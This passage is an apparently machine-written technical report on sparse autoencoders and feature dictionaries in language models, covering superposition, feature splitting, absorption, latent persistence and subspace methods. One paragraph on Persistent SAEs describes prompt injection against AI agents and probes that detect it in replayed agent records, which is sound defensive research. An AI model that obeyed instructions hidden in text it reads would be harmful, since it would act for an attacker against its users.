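# General and context-specific features in learned dictionaries

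## How a dictionary of features is learned and compared

A language model is a neural network that transforms its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). This list, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, is the token's activation at that layer. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking activations into parts that people can inspect one at a time. It produces a dictionary, which is a long list of directions. Adding a few of these directions in the right amounts approximates any given activation.

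The entries differ greatly in scope. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries on a small language model. They found an entry for French, which appears in many kinds of documents. Another entry fires mostly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE that is specific to citations in one kind of document.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this word starts with S". A latent is one learned entry of a dictionary, and it might not match a feature. Many researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it hard to ask whether a dictionary's latents match the model's features.

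### Features as directions

Dictionary learning assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) would expect the activation for the token "Canada" to be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on.

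A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In what researchers call superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one unit of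 a feature also reads as $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ units of its neighbour. These false readings do little harm when features rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small ones. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

If it does carry over, it explains why single neurons make poor units of analysis. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

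### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large stock, the task is to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with two small layers, an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ with one strength per latent:

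$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then builds a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$, which determine when it fires and how strongly. It also has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

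$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths and multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$, so every active latent adds to the loss. Training could lower the penalty without activating fewer latents by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. To prevent that, most researchers hold the decoder directions at length one, while Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The SAE receives only activations, with no labels.

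The penalty has a side effect, in that it pulls all strengths towards zero, including those of latents that ought to fire. Gao and colleagues therefore use a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents. Two variants are common. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ active latents per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.

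### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The feature "country" has direction (1, 0), and "starts with C" has direction (0, 1). The activation is (3, 0) for "France", (0, 4) for "cat" and (3, 4) for "Canada".

The first dictionary has two latents, whose decoder directions are those two directions. Its encoder rows equal its decoder directions, and all offsets are zero. For "Canada", the encoder computes $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 3$ for the country latent and $0 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 4$ for the letter latent. The decoder returns $3 \times (1, 0) + 4 \times (0, 1) = (3, 4)$, which reconstructs the input perfectly. Two latents are active, and the sparsity penalty is $7\lambda$.

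If TopK with $k = 1$ limits this dictionary to one active latent per token, only the letter latent stays active on "Canada", so the reconstruction is (0, 4) and the squared error is 9. Adding a third latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) removes this error. On "Canada" the three latents have values 3, 4 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. TopK keeps the 5, and the reconstruction is $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which is exact. "France" and "cat" still activate the country latent and the letter latent respectively, so all three tokens are reconstructed exactly with one latent each.

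Training an SAE with the ordinary penalty favors the same change, because a single strength of 5 adds $5\lambda$ to the loss instead of $7\lambda$. The SAE would need different encoder weights, since with the ones above all three latents would fire on "Canada" and the reconstruction would overshoot to (6, 8). The drawback is that the country latent no longer fires on the name of a country, a small case of what researchers call feature absorption.

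### Width and L0

Two settings decide how finely a dictionary divides its inputs. Width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on one input. The example above went from width 2 and an L0 of about 1.3 (one active latent each for "France" and "cat", two for "Canada") to width 3 and an L0 of 1. Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. For Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, each with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so its width overstates how many latents it uses.

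A larger dictionary can have narrower latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with shapes that come in three colours and three forms. Six latents, one per colour and one per form, can describe every shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active per shape. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones like this.

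Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, though most researchers have treated it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. They built artificial activations from five known features, with two present on average, and made the first tend to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents included a negative component of it.

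In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features had a higher error, 4.88, under the same limit. Training to reduce reconstruction error therefore favours the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low. An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, though many latents remain correct. The artificial features were all at right angles, which real ones presumably are not. Still, the L0 that their diagnostic selected for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, coincided with the best results at detecting labelled properties. They concluded that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

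### Comparing latents

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes. Latent 12 in one dictionary therefore has no special relation to latent 12 in another. To find out whether a latent recurs in another dictionary, a researcher needs a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing latents.

The commonest measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$:

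$$\cos(d_j, d_k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\lVert d_j \rVert \, \lVert d_k \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It works only for dictionaries trained on the same place in the same model, because separately trained models have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compare latents across models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They run the same text through two models and correlate the strengths of two latents, one from each model, token by token. A correlation near 1 means the latents rise and fall together.

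Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. A simpler method, many-to-one matching, pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if that counterpart is already paired with another latent. When the three-latent dictionary of the worked example is matched to the two-latent one, one-to-one matching pairs the country latents and the letter latents and leaves the "Canada" latent without a partner. Many-to-one matching pairs "Canada" with the letter latent, at a cosine of 0.8. The choice hardly matters between real dictionaries of equal width. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules gave almost the same set of matched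 latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

Cosine similarity is a matter of degree, but most studies count two latents as a match when it reaches 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues take this threshold from Leask and colleagues, who used it for a different purpose, to identify which latents in a larger dictionary add information missing from a smaller one. In dictionaries for the model GPT-2, latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4. Both thresholds came from exploratory analysis.

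Some evidence supports the convention. Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities of matched latents form two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for poor ones, so a cut between them has some meaning. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7, so chance does not produce values this high. But in the tests of Gerasimov and colleagues, a stricter threshold lowered the share of recurring latents for every type of SAE, while the order of the types stayed the same. Comparisons made at one threshold are therefore safer than any single percentage, and *PhysSAE* (2026) sensibly reports the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 side by side.

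Two latents can point the same way without doing the same thing. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together with directions at right angles, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. In practice, though, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of recurring latents and their best matches in small language models, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best matches.

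Comparing effects on the model's output is a stricter test of whether two latents match. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) took SAEs of image models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, and removed a latent from one SAE and then its match from another. Even among pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, the second removal failed to reproduce the effect of the first in 208 of 512 cases in one setting, and in 21% and 11% of cases in the other two. No pair that missed this threshold succeeded in any setting. The threshold is therefore better for ruling out a match than for confirming one.

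### Testing and using latents

Precision and recall describe how well a latent detects a feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. In the three-latent example, the country latent fires on "France" but not on "Canada", so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.67.

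The same measures apply to a verbal explanation of a latent. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" covers all of those cases but also many other uses of *stop*, yet an automated scoring method rated it highly.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations with labelled examples, for instance to tell happy tweets from unhappy ones. Because the examples need labels, the researcher must know beforehand what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see SAEs as most useful when nobody has yet named the property.

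Ablation subtracts a latent's contribution (its strength times its decoder direction) from the activation and runs the later layers on what is left. The change in the output shows the latent's effect. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Anthropic used a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers.

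### Few and broad, or many and exact

Training does not determine how wide or sparse a dictionary should be, and reconstruction error is a poor guide. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a model's features, but a summary leaves things out. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task, which is sensible but leaves open what makes an entry suit a task. A latent for countries in general could provide an explanation that holds in new texts, yet it may fire wrongly or fail to fire on particular countries. A latent for "Canada" may be right every time it fires but not help explain text about France.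 It remains unclear whether a dictionary's entries should be few and broadly valid or many and exact.

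## What it means for a feature to be general or specific

A latent might be called "broadly valid" because it represents a broad category, works in many kinds of text, stays relevant through a long passage, still appears in a larger dictionary, reappears when someone retrains the SAE, or has a counterpart in another model. Researchers often use "general", "high-level" or "global" for several of these properties at once. Each property needs its own test, and a latent can pass one test and fail another.

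### Six senses and their tests

Breadth of meaning is a relation between two features, a broader parent and a narrower child. The word "short" always starts with S, but most words that start with S are not "short", so "starts with S" is the parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. The child's set then lies inside the parent's, and anyone with labelled inputs can check this by counting.

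Without labels, the test has to rely on the latents themselves. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measure how often the parent latent is active when the child latent is, using SAEs trained on images:

$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$$

A high probability is not enough to identify a parent, since a latent that fired on every input would count as the parent of every other latent. They therefore also check that the images activating the parent are less alike than those activating the child. For example, images of tennis in general should be less alike than images of tennis rackets. A latent can also be a parent when the probability is low. In the three-latent dictionary of the worked example, the country latent does not fire on "Canada", so the probability is zero even though Canada is a country.

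A latent's range of domains is the set of text types in which it fires correctly. A latent for the programming language Python might be right nearly every time in code forums but wrong in articles about snakes, so testing its range means computing precision and recall separately for each type of text. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. A latent detects a concept if it fires on all of the concept's cases, even if it also fires on other things. It separates the concept if it fires on all of those cases and nothing else in the data. It approximates the concept if the mismatch between its firing and the concept is small over a wider space, which can include inputs unlike any in the data. A latent can therefore separate a concept perfectly in one collection of texts and still fire wrongly outside it.

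A latent can fire on text from every domain without representing anything specific to those domains. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), many highly active latents reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse rather than the concepts of a particular domain.

A latent's duration is the number of tokens over which its information persists in a text. To measure it, a researcher finds the tokens where the latent fires and checks whether later activations still point in its direction.

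To test whether a latent persists across widths, a researcher trains a larger dictionary on the same activations and looks for a latent with the same direction and firing pattern. Both must match, because a latent can keep its direction while its firing pattern changes. In the worked example, the country latent has the same direction in the larger dictionary but no longer fires on "Canada". Sometimes the larger dictionary has no counterpart. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that is replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

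The test for recurrence across seeds is to retrain the SAE many times and count matches. Gerasimov and colleagues compare one SAE with $N$ others and estimate the probability that a latent reappears as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match}}{N}$$

With $N = 95$, they call a latent stable if $\hat{p}$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Testing recurrence across training data requires a separate experiment that changes the text and keeps the seed fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues all gave every SAE in a comparison the same data in the same order, so their results only measure recurrence across seeds. Recurrence also matters for explanations because, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a description of a latent may not transfer to runs where the latent has no counterpart.

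The test for presence in another model is the one that Lan and colleagues use, a correlation of firing strengths on the same text.

### Duration and the Persistent SAE

Of the six, duration is the one researchers most often conflate with breadth of meaning. A standard SAE cannot represent duration because it encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) proves that minimizing the training loss, which is a sum over tokens, is equivalent to assuming that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token. Real activations don't fit this assumption. In the models studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses an attention module to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens and a sparse dictionary to describe the rest.

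Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary SAE but reserve 20% of its latents as "high-level" before training. They add a loss term that is low when these latents respond similarly to adjacent tokens of one text and differently to tokens of different texts. The term does not apply to the other 80%. They describe the information meant for the reserved group as "high-level or global", such as meaning and intent, and the rest as "low-level or local", such as a word's grammatical gender. This definition assumes that information that persists across more tokens is also more abstract.

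One of their own experiments suggests that the link is loose, since greater duration helped to recognise a particular text but not its topic. They compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier token instead of the one just before it, which favours latents that stay constant for longer. The accuracy of simple probes on the resulting latents rose by 0.11 for identifying which exam question a token came from, but fell by 0.02 for the question's subject and by 0.10 for the token's part of speech.

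Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, dispense with the reserved group and let each latent learn its own timescale. They first measured duration in ordinary SAEs. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the size of the activation at token $t$ along the decoder direction of latent $j$. The persistence of the latent after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}$$

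A latent's persistence equals 1 if the signal is as strong $\tau$ tokens later as when the latent fired, and 0 if the signal has returned to its average. In natural documents, the median latent's persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens. When Luo and colleagues assembled sequences from sentences of different documents, it fell to about zero much sooner. Persistence therefore depends on the document being continuous.

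A Persistent SAE builds this into the dictionary. At each token the encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ in the usual way, and each latent mixes it into a running state $h_j^{(t)}$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. Suppose a latent fires once with strength 10. If $\lambda_j = 0.1$, its state is 9 at that token, 0.9 at the next and 0.09 after that. If $\lambda_j = 0.9$, its state starts at 1 but is still about 0.35 ten tokens later. Training adjusts $\lambda_j$ along with the other weights, so a latent ends up with a high $\lambda_j$ if carrying its state forward helps the decoder reconstruct later activations.

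Luo and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Gemma 2 2B. They call the 1% of latents with the highest $\lambda_j$ slow and the 50% with the lowest fast. These cut-offs divide a continuous scale and depend on the dictionary. The median $\lambda_j$, below which a latent counts as fast, rose from 0.125 for Pythia-160M to 0.338 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

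Fast latents were easier to explain from local context. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the passages where it fired most strongly, then used that description to predict where else the latent would fire. Fast latents scored 0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 on Gemma, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for slow ones. Typical fast latents respond to the word "function" in JavaScript code or the phrase "all of". The test favours fast latents because it scores only the activation at each token and ignores the accumulated state. Slow latents also fire disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions, where the current word gives little clue to what the latent represents.

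Slow latents tracked a passage's subject better than randomly chosen ones. Luo and colleagues joined segments of exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token. They scored the probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On Gemma, a probe using only the slowest 1% of latents reached 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for the whole dictionary. Choosing latents by $\lambda_j$, which needs no subject labels, worked nearly as well as choosing them with labels.

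The slow latents' accumulated state tracks the subject much more closely than their activations at single tokens do. In a sequence covering four subjects, the average cosine similarity between states was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects. For the same latents' activations at single tokens, the difference was 0.03. Some of the benefit comes from averaging alone. When Luo and colleagues smoothed all the latents of an ordinary SAE with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.9, a probe on the full dictionary reached 0.91, higher than with the Persistent SAE. But the share of variance that the reconstruction explained fell from 73% to 33% at best. The Persistent SAE still explained 73% and concentrated the subject information in a few latents.

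Even a slow latent's state decays quickly. One slow latent in Gemma, for microbial biomass in alpine and tundra environments, has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.785, so less than half of its state remains after three tokens. Such a latent has to keep firing to track a subject over hundreds of tokens.

Luo and colleagues suggest that carried state and repeated firing both contributed to their results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They replayed records of agents' work through Gemma and trained probes to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text. Fast latents and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal there, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while slow latents retained more of the signal. When Gemma was asked whether an injection had occurred, steering with directions built from slow latents also had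 the largest effect on its answer. Gemma was only monitoring the records, so the steering result does not show that slow latents would change what an agent does.

Learned timescales compare well with the earlier methods. The Persistent SAE adds about 16,000 coefficients and explained 73% of the variance on Gemma, while Temporal Feature Analysis needed an attention module of about a billion parameters and explained 62%. The Temporal SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the Persistent SAE on Pythia and slightly worse on Gemma, but the group of latents it designates "high-level" before training did not reliably contain the longer-lasting ones. Bhalla and colleagues reported that on Pythia this group changed less abruptly between neighbouring tokens than the other latents did (0.09 against 0.17, where lower is smoother). Luo and colleagues retrained the method and found the opposite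 (0.18 against 0.11), although the two studies agree on Gemma.

### Where the senses come apart

How long a latent stays active does not determine how many domains it fires in. The latent for "all of" is fast and fires in varied contexts. Another fast latent in the same dictionary responds to the terms of software licences, which belong to one kind of document. The latent for alpine microbes is slow, but its subject appears in a far narrower range of texts than "all of" does.

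A broad feature also may not recur across training runs. In one of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained, a latent fires on definite articles and other common words of formal and legal language. Its description was accurate (a score of 0.91 out of 1), but its best match in a second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and was described as firing on punctuation and short connecting words. A much narrower latent, for percent signs, had a counterpart in the second run. Gerasimov and colleagues list a latent for proper nouns, a very broad class, among those that almost never reappear.

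These are selected cases. On average, latents that fire more often do recur more, but the connection is weak. When Lim and colleagues used firing frequency alone to distinguish recurring from non-recurring latents, the AUC was only 0.61.

In the table, a dash marks a test with no reported result for that latent. The rows for "short" and "punctuation marks" are illustrations, not measured latents.

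| Latent | Meaning | Domains | Duration | Wider dictionary | Other seeds | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | narrow | many | brief | — | could recur | could recur |
| punctuation marks | broad | many | brief | splits | — | — |
| articles in legal language | fairly broad | formal and legal | — | — | no match | — |
| percent signs | narrow | — | — | — | match | — |
| proper nouns | broad | — | — | — | almost never recurs | — |
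| "all of" | narrow | many | fast | — | — | — |
| software licences | narrow | one | fast | — | — | — |
| alpine microbes | narrow | one | slow | — | — | — |

"Global" and "local" can therefore refer to any of six properties, rather than to the two ends of one scale. Evidence that slow latents track a subject is not evidence that parent latents do, and a latent that reappears under every seed may still fire wrongly in an unfamiliar kind of text. A claim that general latents explain more or steer better can only be assessed if we know which of the six properties the experiment measured.

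## Why larger dictionaries split features

Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same small model. The dictionary with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

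One of the three latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction is useful for predicting the next token. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another, and the digit latent gives digits a much lower score as the next token. The third latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it responds to a token that decodes to six spaces.

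Other latents split in the same way. At width 512, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. At width 16,384, a latent for "the" in writing on machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The more specific latents therefore carry information about the model's predictions that the broad one leaves out. The latents don't form a strict tree, though, because they can merge as well as split as the dictionary gets wider.

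Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features, many of them in tight clusters. On this view, splitting brings a dictionary closer to the model's own features. Later work suggests that much of the splitting comes from the training objective and would continue even after the dictionary had reached those features.

### Counting the pieces

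In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting within a single dictionary, using the first letter of a token as a property with known labels. They trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and ranked the latents by weight. They then trained a new probe on the top latent alone, another on the top two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as another piece of the same feature.

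In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, the feature for an initial L is split between two latents. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", and F1 rises sharply when the probe uses both. For the letter N, F1 stays almost flat as the probe uses more latents, so one latent is nearly enough to detect the feature.

The threshold was based on inspecting cases like these, where splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and it tends to miss splits in which one latent covers few cases. Suppose two latents have no false positives and together cover every case. If the first covers 82% of cases, its F1 is 0.90 and the second adds 0.10. If the first covers 95%, its F1 is 0.974 and the second adds 0.026, which is too little to count as a split. The threshold will therefore usually miss a latent for a single word.

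Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, features for letters split into more pieces when L0 was lower. A wider dictionary has more room to split features, but sparsity seems to drive the splitting.

### Saving activity

The "Canada" latent in the worked example lowered the penalty by activating in place of two latents. Two perpendicular latents with strengths $a$ and $b$ incur a penalty of $\lambda(a+b)$, while a single latent in the direction of their sum incurs $\lambda\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is always less. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one latent instead of two frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

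When width is limited, such combinations compete with rare features for latents. For example, a dictionary with three latents and $\lambda = 0.1$ might have to represent three perpendicular features, A, B and C, each with strength 1. Two latents represent A and B, and the third could represent either C or the combination of A and B. A latent for C lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time C occurs, because without it the reconstruction misses C entirely. A latent for the combination lowers the loss by only about 0.056 each time A and B occur together. But if A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C, the combination lowers the total loss more, so the dictionary does better with no latent for C, even though it has as many latents as there are features.

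A wider dictionary would have room for C, but also for more combinations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, analyzed what happens when width is unlimited. If a token activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing from the dictionary's constant offset to that token's activation can reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore needs only one active latent per token, and it has a separate latent for every ray, or distinct direction from the offset, along which data lie. Tokens very close to the offset need no latent.

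The number of rays depends on the data. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. A language model's activations vary in far more ways. Unless they lie on a limited number of rays, the objective does not stop the splitting at the idealized set that Bricken and colleagues had in mind.

### Features with more than one dimension

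Some features seem to need more than one dimension, although the argument so far treats each as a single direction. For example, in several language models the days of the week lie in order around a rough circle. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that latents with one direction each are bound to fragment such a feature.

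For example, suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent is active at a time. The best reconstruction is the nearest point along that latent's direction, so an activation at an angle $\alpha$ from that direction has an error of $\sin\alpha$. To keep the error at or below 0.1, the angle must be at most 5.7 degrees, so each latent covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees. Covering all 360 degrees takes 32 latents. If strengths could be negative, half as many would be enough, since each direction would also cover the opposite side of the circle.

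Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound. Suppose a feature's activations fill a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in $m$ dimensions, and at most $k$ latents may be active for it, with $k$ less than $m$. To reconstruct every activation with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. With one active latent the exponent is $m-1$, so at a relative error of 0.1 each extra dimension multiplies the requirement by roughly ten. If $m$ latents can be active together and their strengths can take either sign, $m$ perpendicular directions are enough and there is no need to split.

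An SAE trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty tends to split features anyway. For an activation at 45 degrees on the circle, two perpendicular latents have a total strength of 1.41, while a single latent pointing straight at the activation has a strength of 1 and so incurs a smaller penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary with only the perpendicular directions is not a minimum of the loss, because turning a spare latent towards the diagonal lowers the loss. They then argue, less formally, that this continues until every activation has a latent close to it. The proof relies on the penalty, so it doesn't carry over directly to TopK SAEs, which could use two of their active latents for a circle with no penalty beyond the places those latents take up.

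SAEs fragment features much more in artificial data than in real models. Dalili and Mahdavi embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions and trained five standard types of SAE with 256 latents each. The SAEs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents. In contrast, a standard SAE for GPT-2 had 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. GPT-2's activations on prompts about time need 14 dimensions to capture 90% of their variance, and covering a full sphere in 14 dimensions to a relative error of 0.1 would take more than ten trillion directions. Either the activations fill very little of that space, as might be expected with only seven days to represent, or the SAE combines latents or has larger errors.

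Dalili and Mahdavi also grouped similar decoder directions into clusters and divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. The directions are clearly redundant, but far from exponentially so. The ratios somewhat overstate the redundancy because the dimension count leaves out a fifth of the variance.

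Their remedy, the Subspace-Aware SAE, makes a group of directions the basic entry of the dictionary. For an activation $x$, each group $g$ has an encoder block $E_g$ that computes several numbers, $p_g = E_g x$. The SAE keeps the $s$ groups for which the vector $p_g$ is longest and sets the others to zero. Each remaining group has a decoder block $D_g$, and the reconstruction is the sum over those groups:

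$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \text{kept}} D_g\, p_g$$

The numbers within a group can be positive or negative and have no sparsity penalty, so one group of two directions can represent every point on the circle exactly. A separate penalty on each product $D_gE_g$ discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a single feature has no more dimensions than a group has directions, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group.

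The GPT-2 dictionary has 2,048 groups of six directions, with ten groups active per token, which corresponds to a width of 12,288 and an L0 of 60. One group fires on days, months, years and seasons, and the seasons appear within it in cyclic order. The standard SAE uses dozens of latents to represent the same concepts.

In the fairest comparison, every type of SAE was trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The subspace version had less absorption than TopK, the best of the five standard types (mean scores of 0.046 and 0.114). Its entries were about as easy to explain in words (0.833 and 0.831), but it explained slightly less variance (98.9% against 99.3%).

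Splitting features into fewer pieces may also reduce the training data needed, since training can't improve a latent that never fires on the training text. A subspace SAE trained on 150 million tokens nearly matched the reconstruction quality of a standard one trained on 300 million. Using less data matters because most of the computing time goes to running the language model. For Mistral-7B, collecting the activations for a million tokens took about 197 seconds, while the SAE's computations took about 8 seconds.

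However, a researcher learns less from a group than from a latent. "Tuesday" is now a position inside a group whose axes have no obvious meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often had to inspect these positions by hand. A group that covers days, months, years and seasons may also be broader than any one feature of the model.

### Which latents can coexist

A wide dictionary has room for "dog" as well as "labrador", so it is not obvious why the general latent should disappear when the specific ones arrive. Dorrell explains this with a condition that any two latents must meet in an optimal dictionary trained with the ordinary penalty. Let $z_j$ be the strength of latent $j$, and rescale it by its average over all tokens:

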